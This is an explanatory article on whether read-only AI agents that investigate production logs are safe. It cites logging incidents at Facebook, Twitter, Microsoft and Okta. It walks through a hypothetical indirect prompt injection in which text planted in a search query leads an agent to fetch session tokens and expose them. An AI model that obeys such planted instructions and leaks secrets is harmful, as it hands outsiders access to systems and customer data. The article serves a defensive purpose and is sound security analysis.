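# Secrets in production logs and AI agents with read-only access

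## Production logs and the AI agents that read them

A production log is the running record that a live software system keeps of its own activity. "Production" means the copy of a system that real customers use, as opposed to the copies developers use to try things out. When something happens in production, such as a page request or a lost database connection, the program involved writes a log entry, usually with a time, a severity level, a message and some data fields. When the system breaks, engineers read the entries to find out why.

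Over the past two years, the large cloud and monitoring companies have begun to sell AI agents that read production logs. Buyers often regard read-only agents as safe because they cannot change anything. When customers ask whether they can try its agent "without affecting production systems," Microsoft points them to a read-only mode. *Balancing speed and safety*, a post on Amazon's cloud security blog, recommends read-only access for any agent that reads text from outsiders. The case against relying on read-only access starts from the facts that programs record passwords and access tokens in logs by mistake and that outsiders can get their own text into them.

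### What a log entry contains

Here is an invented log entry from an online shop's web server. It follows the Combined Log Format, a common layout for web server logs.

```
203.0.113.24 - - [14/Oct/2026:09:31:07 +0000] "GET /search?q=red+kettle HTTP/1.1" 500 312 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64)"
```

| Field | In this entry | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 203.0.113.24 | The server, which takes it from the network connection (it may belong to a proxy in between) |
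| Identity | - | The visitor's machine, if the server asks; servers hardly ever do |
| Username | - | The visitor, on pages where the web server itself demands a login |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:31:07 | The server's clock |
| Request line | GET /search?q=red+kettle HTTP/1.1 | **The visitor** |
| Status code | 500 | The server; codes that begin with 5 mean a fault on its side |
| Size | 312 | The server, which counts the bytes it sent back |
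| Referer | - | **The visitor**, whose browser reports the page it came from (here, none) |
| User agent | Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) | **The visitor**, whose browser describes itself |

The server generates the time, status code and size itself, but copies the request line, Referer and user agent from the client's request. Browsers normally fill these in accurately, but nothing forces them to, and anyone with a short script can send a request whose user agent is a paragraph of English. *Log Files*, the logging page in the Apache web server's manual, warns that logs may contain text from the client "without escaping", that is, without first neutralising special characters. The warning concerns control characters, a problem much older than language models. The page also advises against trusting the username when the status code is 401, because the server has not yet checked who the visitor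 is.

Error messages mix the two kinds of text more thoroughly. If the shop's search program fails on "red kettle", it includes the search in the error message so that its developers can see what the visitor typed. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that error messages typically include the input that triggered them, so an ordinary user can place text in a company's cloud logs without special privileges.

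Cloud providers' audit logs have the same division. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) sort the fields in these logs into those the provider derives and those the client supplies. Client-supplied fields include request parameters, user agents and the names of stored files. The provider rightly records these verbatim, because altering them would make the log poor evidence. For security logs, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists five fields that an attacker can fill: the user agent, the requested address, the payload, the domain name in a lookup, and the username in a login attempt.

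Many newer systems write structured entries, with a fixed layout and a name for every field. These can hold far more than a web server's single line. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Logs* documentation gives a sample entry for a successful login, which contains the user's name, the network address, and the bodies of the request and response. Asterisks replace the password, but the response still has a field named "token", with a placeholder where a real system would have put the actual token.

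### Why companies collect so much in one place

A large service consists of many programs on many machines, each with its own log. A single customer's failed order may produce entries in a dozen of them. Companies therefore run software that reads the log files on each machine, splits the entries into fields, labels them with the machine and program they came from, and sends them to one searchable platform. OpenTelemetry describes joining entries by time, by origin, or by an identifier passed along with a request from program to program. Security agencies also encourage centralisation. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and American and other partners lists central collection and correlation of logs as one of four key factors in detecting intruders.

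According to Apache, an access log grows by a megabyte or more per 10,000 requests, so a company that handles ten million requests a day adds about a gigabyte daily from that log alone. Engineers accept this volume because they cannot tell in advance which details will matter. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and logs, observes that the most useful entries are often rare ones buried among routine messages, and that failures tend to emerge at the end of long causal chains. Apache likewise advises recording everything and filtering later. A company that follows this advice also keeps whatever its programs recorded by accident for as long as it keeps its logs.

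### How an agent investigates a fault

The simplest use of a model on logs involves no agent, and an engineer chooses what the model receives. In Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, the engineer selects one log entry and clicks a button, and the software sends its text to Gemini with a request to summarise it.

With an agent, the model chooses which evidence to inspect. *EviRCA* (2026), a paper on finding the root causes of faults, describes a line of systems in which the model makes this choice repeatedly, often writing the code to inspect the evidence as well. *Investigate Issues*, the manual for an agent made by the monitoring company Datadog, describes a commercial version. An investigation starts when an alert fires or an engineer types a question. The model forms hypotheses about the cause, queries the data to test them, and revises them based on the results.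 It repeats this until it reaches a conclusion or marks the case inconclusive.

In each round of that loop, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here a log query. Ordinary software runs the query on the log platform with the permissions the company has granted the agent. The software then adds the matching entries as text to the model's context, which is all the text given to the model at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Text from the shop's visitors therefore ends up in the same context as the engineers' instructions. The model then produces either another tool call or its report.

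Microsoft's *Diagnose with Azure observability in Azure SRE Agent* gives a worked example. A user complains that a web application is throwing errors. The agent checks the application's logs and measurements and finds no failures, restarts or traffic. The user then pastes in an error message about a supplier's rate limit. The agent requests every line of a different component's console log that contains "rate" or "limit". It concludes that this component has been sending bursts of 40 requests a minute against a configured limit of 5, and recommends slowing the requests down.

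The query in this example matches fragments of words, so it would also return any line containing "generated" or "migrate", along with everything else on that line. A broad search is reasonable when the cause of a fault is unknown, but it means that accidents of wording determine which log entries enter the model's context, and no person has looked at those entries. Agents also widen their searches as they work. *Meet the new Bits Investigation* (Green, Tai and Bujnowski) describes a case in which Datadog's agent, investigating a single spike in delays, extended its queries over several days and traced the problem to servers that had failed to restart. According to the article, a typical investigation takes three to four minutes and can finish before the on-call engineer has opened a laptop.

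Several such products are on the market:

- AWS DevOps Agent reads metrics, logs and request traces from Amazon's own monitoring service and from outside platforms such as Splunk and Datadog, plus code changes and deployment records, according to AWS.
- Azure SRE Agent reads application and system logs, metrics, records of configuration changes and the state of a customer's Azure resources.
- Datadog's Bits Investigation, formerly Bits AI SRE, draws on metrics, logs, traces, maps of how services connect, and the company's written procedures, as heise online's *Datadog expands observability platform to autonomous AI team colleague* (2026) reports.
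- Gemini Cloud Assist investigations, the subject of Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations*, review logs, configurations and metrics within one project or application.

Many teams use none of these. Amazon has observed, according to InfoQ (2026), that engineers often begin an investigation with a general AI coding tool they have connected to their logs. A common way to connect the two is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI agents to outside tools and data.

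### The argument in five premises

The argument that read-only log access is still a risk depends on four terms.

A **secret** is any value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, token or session identifier. The service that receives the value does not check how the sender obtained it.

A **read-only agent** is an AI model that chooses its own tool calls but whose tools may only retrieve data, not change the systems they query. Commercial products do not always meet this definition exactly. Google Cloud promises that the access token behind an investigation is "never used for mutating data". AWS DevOps Agent's tools cannot alter a customer's resources, except that they can open tickets and support cases. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* shows that even an agent at the "Reader" level can acknowledge and close alerts.

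In **indirect prompt injection**, an outsider places instructions in data that a model later reads, hoping the model will follow them. It is indirect because the outsider never converses with the model. Instead, the agent fetches the text itself while doing its work.

An **output channel** is any route by which information leaves the agent. Output channels include the report to the engineer, any links or images in that report, and the tickets and chat messages in which these products publish their findings. The arguments of tool calls are also output channels. For example, a search tool only retrieves information, but a search sent to an outside service gives that service the search terms.

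With these in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Logs contain usable secrets. "Usable" matters, because a token that expired last week opens nothing.
2. Read access lets the agent retrieve them. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, a technical guide, includes among the agent's minimum permissions the right to filter log events, an operation that returns the text of the entries it matches.
3. Outsiders can write text that the agent reads. Reaching the log is not enough; one of the agent's queries has to return the entry.
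4. Models sometimes follow such text.
5. The agent has an output channel that an outsider can observe.

Therefore an outsider can obtain secrets through an agent that cannot change anything.

In the invented shop, an outsider would begin the attack by submitting a search that contains instructions and makes the search program fail. The failure raises an alert, and the agent retrieves the failed requests, including the instructions. If the model follows them, it runs a second query for entries that contain session identifiers and puts the results where the outsider can see them. The log platform's read-only restriction would not block either query, since both only read data.

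Premises 3 and 4 make this an attack, because they mean an outsider can choose when to try and what to ask for. Without them, secrets could still leak by accident, for instance if an agent quoted a log line containing a password in a ticket that a customer can see.

The conclusion is about what can happen, not how often it does. It applies only when all the premises hold in the same investigation. It does not apply to an agent that reads visitors' text but cannot access the logs that contain secrets, or to one whose reports reach only people already entitled to those secrets.

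A defence therefore works by breaking at least one premise. Deleting secrets before programs store their log entries is aimed at premise 1, and removing them as entries pass from the log to the agent is aimed at premise 2. A record of who wrote each piece of text lets software keep visitors' words away from the model (premise 3) or limit what the model can do after reading them (premise 4). Inspecting what the agent sends out is aimed at premise 5. Each premise needs only one instance to be true, so a filter that removes 99 of 100 live passwords from a log has not broken its premise.

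## Which secrets appear in logs and how they get there

Logs do contain secrets. Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft have each admitted to accidentally logging passwords or tokens, and researchers have traced similar mistakes in open-source software to particular lines of code. Nobody appears to have measured how common this is. The first premise also holds only if the secrets are usable, which depends on what kind they are and, for some kinds, on how old the log entry is.

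### What each kind of secret unlocks

| Kind | What it unlocks | How long it usually lasts | Is possession enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | The actions its issuer allowed, such as reading one customer's orders | Minutes to hours | Yes, unless the service ties it to a device |
| Session identifier | Whatever the logged-in user can do on the site | Hours to weeks, or until the user logs out | Usually |
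| Credential | Whatever the account can do, often including obtaining new tokens | Until somebody changes it | Usually for an API key. A password may need a second factor, and a database may accept connections only from the company's own network |

Product names don't reliably show which of these kinds a secret is. GitHub's "personal access tokens" can last for months, so they behave like credentials, and the "session tokens" issued by the login company Okta are session identifiers.

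A logged secret is usable if the service still accepts it and the holder can supply anything else the service requires. An expired token grants no access because the service checks the expiry time against its clock and rejects the request. The token may still reveal a username or a list of permissions, since many tokens carry these in readable form.

A hashed password is harder to classify as a secret. Hashing turns a password into a string of characters that nobody can convert back. The service stores the hash, and at each login it hashes what the user typed and compares the results. *Keeping Passwords Secure* (Canahuati, 2019) describes Facebook's version, which adds a "salt" (random characters mixed into each password), a deliberately slow function called scrypt, and a cryptographic key. Someone who finds such a hash in a log cannot log in by typing it into the login page, but they can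 hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. Against Facebook's scheme, they would also need the key. A hash is therefore close to a secret when the password is weak and the hashing scheme is poorly designed. Some Windows networks accept the hash itself as proof of identity, which makes it a secret on those networks.

Logs can also contain encrypted secrets. Apache Zeppelin, a data-analysis tool, logged a user's encrypted key along with the initialization vector, a second value used in decryption. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Logging* that anyone with the log could attempt to decrypt the key offline. They would presumably still need the decryption key, so this is a partial leak.

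A token tied to one device works only if the sender also proves possession of a private key, which never leaves the device and so never reaches the log. A looser method ties the token to a network. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that Okta introduced this for its administrators after a theft in 2023, and that they must now log in again if their network changes. A thief on the same network would probably pass that check. Passwords can have similar protection. For example, Facebook may ask a further question when someone enters the right password from an unfamiliar device or place.

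A secret's name doesn't give anyone access without its value. Someone who reads `DB_PASSWORD` in a log learns that a password exists and what the program calls it. Companies can use this difference to help trace attacks without logging secrets. In a product newsletter, Microsoft (2025) announced "linkable token identifiers" for its sign-in and audit logs, which let analysts follow a token by its identifier.

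### How programs come to log secrets

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, has listed the logging of sensitive information as a weakness since 2006. The entry, *CWE-532*, is titled "Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File" and includes the advice "Do not write secrets into the log files." Few developers would disagree, and most known cases are accidents.

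To study how the accidents happen, Yuan and colleagues searched the public issue trackers of open-source projects and found 949 reports about logging from 93 projects. They kept the 101 issues, from 63 projects, that had a clear description, a known fix and explicit evidence of a security problem, and named this collection SecLogging. Two of the researchers independently categorized each issue, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.762, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

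Four of the cases, all from widely used Apache projects, show quite different mistakes.

The simplest is HADOOP-17510. Hadoop stores and processes large amounts of data across many machines, and it keeps a user logged in with an authentication cookie. When the cookie changed, this line recorded it:

```
LOG.trace("Setting token value to {} ({})", authCookie, oldCookie);
```

The program replaces the two pairs of braces with the new cookie and the old one, so anyone who could read the entry could take over the user's session. The developer had some excuse, because production systems normally discard entries at "trace", the most detailed severity level. But engineers turn on detailed logging when they are investigating a fault, which is also when they are most likely to have an agent read the logs.

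In SAMZA-589, credentials reached the logs even though no line of code mentioned a secret. Samza processes streams of data and keeps its settings in a map, an object that pairs names with values. Java programs convert an object to text through a method called `toString`, and Samza's version returned the entire map, including passwords, API keys and database connection strings. Logging this object therefore wrote every credential in it to the log. The credentials also appeared on a page of the application's user interface.

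Hive, which runs database queries over stored data, had working redaction code but ran it too late. In HIVE-9994, the program passed the raw query to a performance logger, which wrote it to the log, and redacted the query a few lines later. The exposed text was more confidential than secret, mainly table names and user identifiers, but a query that contained a password would have reached the log the same way.

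KAFKA-4056 is the least obvious of the four. Kafka, which passes messages between programs, hides the values of sensitive settings. It also warns engineers about settings it does not recognise, which is useful for catching typing errors. Suppose an engineer misspells a password setting. Kafka does not recognise the name, so it does not hide the value, and the warning looks like this (the setting and password are invented):

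```
The configuration ssl.keystore.pasword = kettle-4471 was supplied but isn't a known config.
```

The engineer sees the warning, corrects the spelling and restarts the program. The password still works and is still in the log.

Secrets also commonly reach logs through error messages. In HIVE-20644, a failing function put its raw arguments into the error text, which the program then logged. The developers wanted the arguments there for the same reason the invented shop logs a visitor's failed search.

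Across the 101 issues, Yuan and colleagues counted the following:

| Category | Issues | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty masking | 43 | 36 with no masking, 7 with masking that failed |
| Sensitive data written to the log | 38 | 20 credentials, 11 users' private data, 7 configuration data |
| Unsafe storage, access or settings | 13 | 10 wrong severity level, 2 injected text, 1 publicly accessible log |
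| Revealing error messages | 7 | 5 exception messages, 2 stack traces |

The table counts only issues that somebody noticed, reported and usually fixed, so it does not measure how often logs contain secrets. It omits mistakes that nobody has spotted and any in companies' private code. Not all 101 issues involve secrets. The single "publicly accessible log" is a Kafka fault that let programs read messages before they were final, and "log" here means Kafka's store of messages. The 20 credential cases undercount the secrets, because the Hadoop cookie is classed as private data and the Samza passwords as configuration data.

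Sources disagree on whether reviewers can catch such mistakes before release. MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective against this weakness, but notes that it finds only "some instances". Yuan and colleagues gave their 101 cases to eight language models. Several models identified at least 70% of the plainly logged credentials, but none correctly diagnosed more than a quarter of the cases of missing masking. Some of those failures were probably disagreements over labels, since a password without masking is also an exposed password. Current models would likely do better than those tested, the best of which was DeepSeek-V3. Missing masking may still be hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that is absent, and the line that causes the leak may contain only the word `config`.

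### How often it happens

No one seems to have directly measured how common secrets are in the production logs of servers. MITRE's entry, revised in October 2026, still gives the prevalence as undetermined for every programming language it lists. The data is probably missing because a researcher would need access to many companies' raw logs, which are the files companies are least willing to share.

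The closest study, *Is Your Private Information Logged?* (Chen, Deo and colleagues, 2026), examined Android phone apps. The researchers set up a test device with a known name, email address and serial number, installed popular apps, and let an automated tool tap and swipe at random. They then searched the logs for those exact values and for common hashes of them. Personal information appeared in the logs of 35 of 83 apps. When they repeated the test with newer versions, it appeared in 51 of 78.

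Most of the matches behind those proportions were trivial. The phone's make or model accounted for 54% of matches in the older app versions and 86% in the newer ones. The researchers did not look for passwords or tokens, and phone logs differ from server logs in many ways. Matches were also rare, with 610 in about 668,000 lines for the older versions and 651 in about 8.7 million lines, or roughly one line in 13,000, for the newer ones. Chen and colleagues argue that developers miss the leaks partly because each log contains so few.

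The study does support the explanation of the Samza case. In the older apps, 28% of the matches were inside JSON, a common format for structured data. A developer who logs a whole JSON object usually writes only the name of a variable, and may have only a vague idea of what the object contains. One app logged a server's entire response, which included the user's name nested several levels down.

In *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, Aghili, Li and Khomh (2025) sampled 2,000 lines from each of 25 public collections of existing logs, most of them unedited. Every collection had timestamps, 80% had network addresses, 36% had details of system configuration, 24% had web addresses and 8% had usernames. Passwords and tokens are not among the 18 common fields the paper lists. This is weak evidence that they are rare, because the researchers looked for frequent fields, not secrets. Several of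 the collections also date from the 1990s, when few websites used access tokens, and organisations that publish their logs have probably chosen harmless ones.

Secrets in source code are much better measured than secrets in logs. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from the security company GitGuardian, reports 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. It also attributes about 28% of leaks to places outside code, such as chat and ticketing tools, where people paste passwords during "urgent troubleshooting". These figures make it plausible that many secrets also reach logs, but they don't measure how many do.

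### Incidents that companies and authorities have confirmed

In May 2018 Twitter asked its users to consider changing their passwords. Twitter hashed passwords before storing them, but a bug wrote them to an internal log before the hashing had finished, the same ordering mistake as in Hive. Twitter found no sign that anyone had misused the log.

Facebook's case was larger, and a regulator later examined it in detail. In March 2019 the company announced that it had found readable passwords in its internal storage. Canahuati expected to notify hundreds of millions of users of Facebook Lite (a version of the app for slow connections), tens of millions of other Facebook users and tens of thousands of Instagram users. Within a month the company found more logs and raised the Instagram figure to millions. It had also reviewed how it stored access tokens and fixed problems there. KrebsOnSecurity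 (2019), citing an unnamed senior employee, reported that thousands of staff could search the passwords and that some dated back to 2012.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2024) reports that the Facebook Lite server logged the passwords of tens of millions of users in the European Union. Facebook had code that removed passwords from data before logging, but had not installed it on that server. Its engineers intended the data to pass through a second server, which ran the code, before anything logged it. Instead, the Facebook Lite server logged the data directly. Facebook attributed this to code changes in November and December 2018.

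Facebook's parent company argued that this was not a data breach, and its internal investigation found no abuse. The Irish Data Protection Commission disagreed, holding that the passwords' availability to employees was already an unauthorised disclosure. It fined the company €91 million, including €75 million for inadequate security. On that reasoning, a company would struggle to defend a log full of passwords by arguing that only its own staff, or its own agent, could read it.

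Microsoft made a similar mistake with tokens more recently. On 18 April 2025 it discovered that it was logging some users' refresh tokens, according to a company statement in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025). A program exchanges a refresh token for new access tokens so that the user does not have to log in again. Microsoft said the logged tokens were short-lived and belonged to a small percentage of users, and it corrected the logging immediately. The company runs one of the world's largest login systems and normally records only metadata about these tokens, but the tokens themselves still reached its logs.

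None of these companies found that anyone had used the secrets, but an intruder did use secrets from Okta, which runs login systems for other companies. When a customer has a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of what the customer's browser sent and received. Okta (2023) warned that these recordings can include cookies and session tokens. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the intruder had access to Okta's support system and opened files belonging to 134 customers. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, reported that the intruder used session tokens from the files to take over the sessions of five of those customers.

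A HAR file differs from a production log in that a browser records it and the customer chooses to send it. But people make HAR files to find out why something failed, which is also why agents read logs, and secrets get into both because the recording includes everything. The incident also shows that session identifiers in troubleshooting data can still work when a thief finds them. The ratio of 5 to 134 is not a success rate, because only some of the files were HAR files with tokens in them and Bradbury does not give the number of attempts.

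The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 was an attack, although it often appears in lists of logging accidents. Many software projects on GitHub use "actions", ready-made steps that run automatically whenever someone changes the code. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists which files have changed. On 14 March an attacker altered it and, according to Esler's *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (2025), redirected all 361 of its tagged versions to the malicious code. Projects set to use an old, trusted version therefore received the malicious code too. It collected secrets from the memory of the machine running the action and, as The Stack (2025) reported, printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

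GitHub's advisory, preserved as CIRCL's *ghsa-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), lists more than 23,000 affected code repositories. All of them used the compromised action, but not all of them necessarily leaked anything. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk.

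These were build logs rather than production logs, and the attacker put the secrets there deliberately. As in the accidental cases, though, the logs were an easy place to read live secrets. Printing the stolen values was enough, so the attacker did not need to send them anywhere.

### Whether short-lived tokens solve the problem

Security engineers can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly, so that the tokens in last month's log are useless to a thief. But an agent investigating a fault mostly reads recent logs, where the tokens may still work.

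Suppose a service issues 600 tokens an hour at a steady rate, each valid for one hour, and logs every token when it issues it. Nobody revokes any of them early. A reader who searches the log then finds:

| Period searched | Tokens in the log | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 minutes | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Last hour | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| Last 24 hours | 14,400 | 600 | 4.2% |
| Last 7 days | 100,800 | 600 | 0.6% |

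When a log search covers a period longer than a token's lifetime, the share of tokens that still work is the lifetime divided by the period, here 1/24 for a full day. The number of working tokens stays at 600 for any longer search, because the additional tokens have all expired. Each entry has a timestamp, so a thief can ignore the expired ones.

Many programs log a token when it is used rather than when it is issued, so it may already be close to expiry when it is logged. If tokens last an hour and their uses are spread evenly over that hour, 75% of the tokens logged in the last 30 minutes still work, compared with about 2% of those logged in the last 24 hours.

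Datadog's agent typically finishes an investigation in three to four minutes, so a one-hour token issued when the fault occurs would still have more than 55 minutes left at the end. An outsider who can cause the fault can also choose when it happens, and a script can use a stolen token within seconds of receiving it.

Much shorter lifetimes would help more. If tokens lasted five minutes, only a sixth of those issued in the last half hour would still work, and one issued when the fault occurred would have a minute or two left when the investigation ended. However, programs would have to request new tokens far more often. They commonly do so with a refresh token, which lasts longer and can also end up in a log, as Microsoft found.

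Some credentials, such as the database connection strings in Samza's configuration, have no expiry date. Somebody has to replace these by hand or set up software to do it, and often nobody does. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of outages. A team that replaces a password has to update every program that uses it, and any program they miss will stop working.

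These figures cover secrets in public code on GitHub, not in logs, and GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets. It is hard to say whether the share for logs would be higher or lower. Public code includes many abandoned hobby projects, whose owners have little reason to replace exposed secrets, while some companies change their production passwords on a schedule. But the owner of a secret on public GitHub may get a warning, while a database password in an internal log can stay there for as long as the company keeps the log. If nobody has changed the password, a thief who finds it a year later can still use it.

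## What read-only access prevents and what it does not

An agent that is allowed to read a log can retrieve any password in it. Premise 2 is therefore close to true by definition, and people who call read-only agents safe rarely dispute it. They usually mean that retrieving a password is harmless if the agent cannot change anything, which conflates two kinds of harm.

### Integrity and confidentiality

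A system keeps its **integrity** if nobody alters its data or settings without permission, and its **confidentiality** if nobody learns its contents without permission. It can lose either one and keep the other.

In October 2026 attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, including Uber. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. A ban on writing would not have prevented the harm, because the harm came from reading the data.

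Read-only permission stops an agent from changing or deleting data. Each request from an agent names an operation, and the cloud provider's permission system checks whether the agent's role allows it. AWS's sample policy for its agent allows eight operations, all of which only retrieve data. Under this policy, the agent cannot delete a database because deletion is not one of the eight. It can still retrieve every log entry containing "password", because two of the operations return log text and the permission system does not check what the text contains.

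The sample policy also applies to every resource in the account. Read-only access doesn't limit how much an agent may read, so a company that wants a limit has to set it separately, for example by naming the logs the agent may open. This protects confidentiality, but AWS warns that an agent with too little access may miss faults that begin in supporting systems it can't see.

### How a secret turns reading into acting

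A role limits only the requests that the agent makes. A secret carries permissions of its own.

Suppose the agent in the invented shop can only run log queries. One log entry contains the connection string that the shop's software uses to add, change and delete orders in the orders database. An outsider who obtains the string connects to the database directly and deletes the orders. The database accepts the connection because the string contains a valid username and password. The agent's read-only restriction works as designed but does not prevent the deletion, because the agent has no part in the connection.

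The agent could use the string itself if it had a tool for running commands or connecting to databases. With only a log-query tool it cannot, so the attack depends on the string reaching somebody else.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, suffered a real attack of this kind through the Fireworks breach. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* gives the sequence:

1. Cursor shared coding agent traces, which are records of what its agents had read and done, with Fireworks through a read-only storage area.
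2. An attacker obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from the storage area.
3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online business tools that Cursor used.
4. Those tools held archived source code, customer emails and more credentials.
5. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to plant tampered copies of a popular extension where Cursor's users download such add-ons. The copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

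An access key for read-only storage thus led, in a few steps, to malicious software in a public download service. This took very few secrets, since Cursor says under 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed. Most of the traces dated from 2025, so some of the credentials had probably been valid for many months. The attacker read the traces without using an agent, so the case is evidence of what someone can do with a secret, but not of how an outsider gets one out of an agent.

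Engineers often cannot tell from a log entry what a key gives access to. On AWS, someone with one key can sometimes assume other roles, and through those roles assume more, so a key that looks minor in the log may give access to a different account. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a tool, TruffleHog AWS Analyze, that identifies a leaked key's owner, collects the key's permissions and follows these role changes for up to two steps.

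A stolen token that only permits reading the same log lets a thief do nothing the agent couldn't already do, though the thief can now read the log without the agent. Making secrets work only from a particular network also limits what a thief can do with them, and Cursor extended such restrictions after the attack.

### Three agents that strain the definition

An agent that diagnoses servers and opens tickets has read-only access to the servers but can write to the ticket system. A false ticket does little damage to integrity, perhaps wasting an hour, unless other software acts on tickets automatically. Confidentiality is the larger concern, because everyone who can see the ticket can read any log text the agent put in it. In a support case, this includes the supplier's staff.

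An agent that fetches web pages fits the definition of read-only because a fetch retrieves data, but the address it requests can also carry data out. Opening some addresses triggers an action, such as confirming an email account or using up a one-time login link. Web server logs contain many addresses. If an agent opened a link that triggers an action to find out why it had failed for a customer, it would carry out that action with a tool its makers had classed as read-only. AWS lets customers list the addresses its agent may fetch, and advises them to include only trusted sources because a page's content could manipulate the agent.

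An agent that only answers its user comes closest to what buyers imagine read-only access to be, but its safety still depends largely on who the user is. Suppose the shop's customer-support staff may question the agent but may not open the logs. Because the agent's role can read the logs, the staff can get log text just by asking for it.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* summarises a remedy from Amazon engineers. The agent passes the user's identity along with each request, and the database or document store, rather than the agent, applies that user's permissions. In their example, a salesperson and an accountant ask the same agent about a customer, and only the accountant can get the invoices. This would work for the shop's support staff. It does less for an investigation that an alert starts overnight, because there is no user whose permissions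 could apply.

### What the restriction is worth

Read-only access prevents the accidents that companies most fear from an agent. Even without an attacker involved, an agent with write access might delete the wrong table, or try to fix a failed login by switching off the check that rejected it. An agent without write access can still burden the log platform with queries and give bad advice, but an engineer has to act on that advice before it changes anything.

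The restriction is also unusually dependable, because the permission system enforces the same limits whatever the model produces. A filter that looks for malicious text will miss some of it, and a model that usually ignores planted instructions may follow one. The Amazon engineers write that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass" permission limits. That seems right for the operations the limits cover, unless the permission system itself has a fault.

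Read-only access also makes an attacker's work harder. An attacker who uses planted text to take control of an agent with write access can do damage at once. With a read-only agent, the attacker still has to get a secret out and use it before somebody replaces it, and the company has a chance to notice at each step. Once the company knows about a leak, it can cancel a leaked password in minutes, but it cannot undo the theft of customer data.

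These are good reasons to prefer a read-only agent to one that can write, but much weaker reasons to let a read-only agent open every log.

### How AWS divides the work with its customers

AWS describes both its own safeguards for AWS DevOps Agent and what it expects of customers. The four safeguards against injected instructions protect different things.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
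|---|---|---|
| Limited write tools | By default, keeps the agent from changing the customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases | Tickets can carry log text |
| Account boundaries | Confine the agent to the accounts whose roles the customer has given it | A secret found inside the boundary may work outside it |
| Injection classifiers | Detect and stop text that looks like an attack | Attacks they fail to recognise; AWS gives no detection rate |
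| A journal the agent cannot alter | Preserves every reasoning step and action, so an attacker cannot have the agent hide them | The journal records a leak but does not stop it |

AWS attributes the classifiers to models with "AI Safety Level 3" protections. That level comes from the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and mainly concerns weapons misuse and model theft, so a buyer can't infer much from it about protection against text planted in logs. The journal presumably also keeps any password the agent quotes in a reasoning step, and the agent cannot remove it.

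Customers have to control who uses the agent, keep its role's permissions narrow, and check any MCP servers they connect. AWS also asks them to ensure that data sources contain "trusted data that is unlikely to be used to attempt prompt injection attacks". A public website's access log cannot meet that condition, because every visitor can add text to it. Taken literally, the advice would rule out using the agent to read these logs, which is one of the product's most ordinary uses.

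Customers are also responsible for personal data. The agent does not filter it out of summaries or chat answers, so AWS recommends that customers redact it before storing their logs. The list of customer responsibilities has no matching item for passwords or tokens, so a company could follow the whole list and still leave an API key in its logs.

The agent is also no longer always read-only, because AWS added optional write actions on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested them three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. Write actions are off until the customer creates a role for them and enables them. An operator must approve each change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions.

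Takayama tried two repairs. The first would have restored a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. It failed because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported operations, even though the role allowed it. The second added a missing network route, and it worked once Takayama pressed "Approve".

These controls limit the change itself quite tightly. But the operator is approving a plan the agent wrote after reading the logs, and visitors' text in those logs may have shaped the plan. An operator who relies on the agent's account of the fault may have no independent reason to refuse.

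### Engineers already read the same logs

Companies have let engineers read production logs for decades, and thousands of Facebook employees could reportedly search passwords stored in the company's logs. An agent with the same access might seem to add no new risk.

In some ways, the agent is a safer reader of the logs than another engineer would be, because it has no grudge against its employer and no laptop to lose. The AWS journal also keeps a more complete record of what the agent reads than most companies keep of what their engineers read.

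Read-only access protects secrets less well when the reader is an agent, because an agent can read far more of the logs than a person. A person who reads one line a second needs more than half an hour for 2,000 lines, and will skip most of them. An agent can load that many into its context with one query, and may run dozens more queries before anyone looks at its report.

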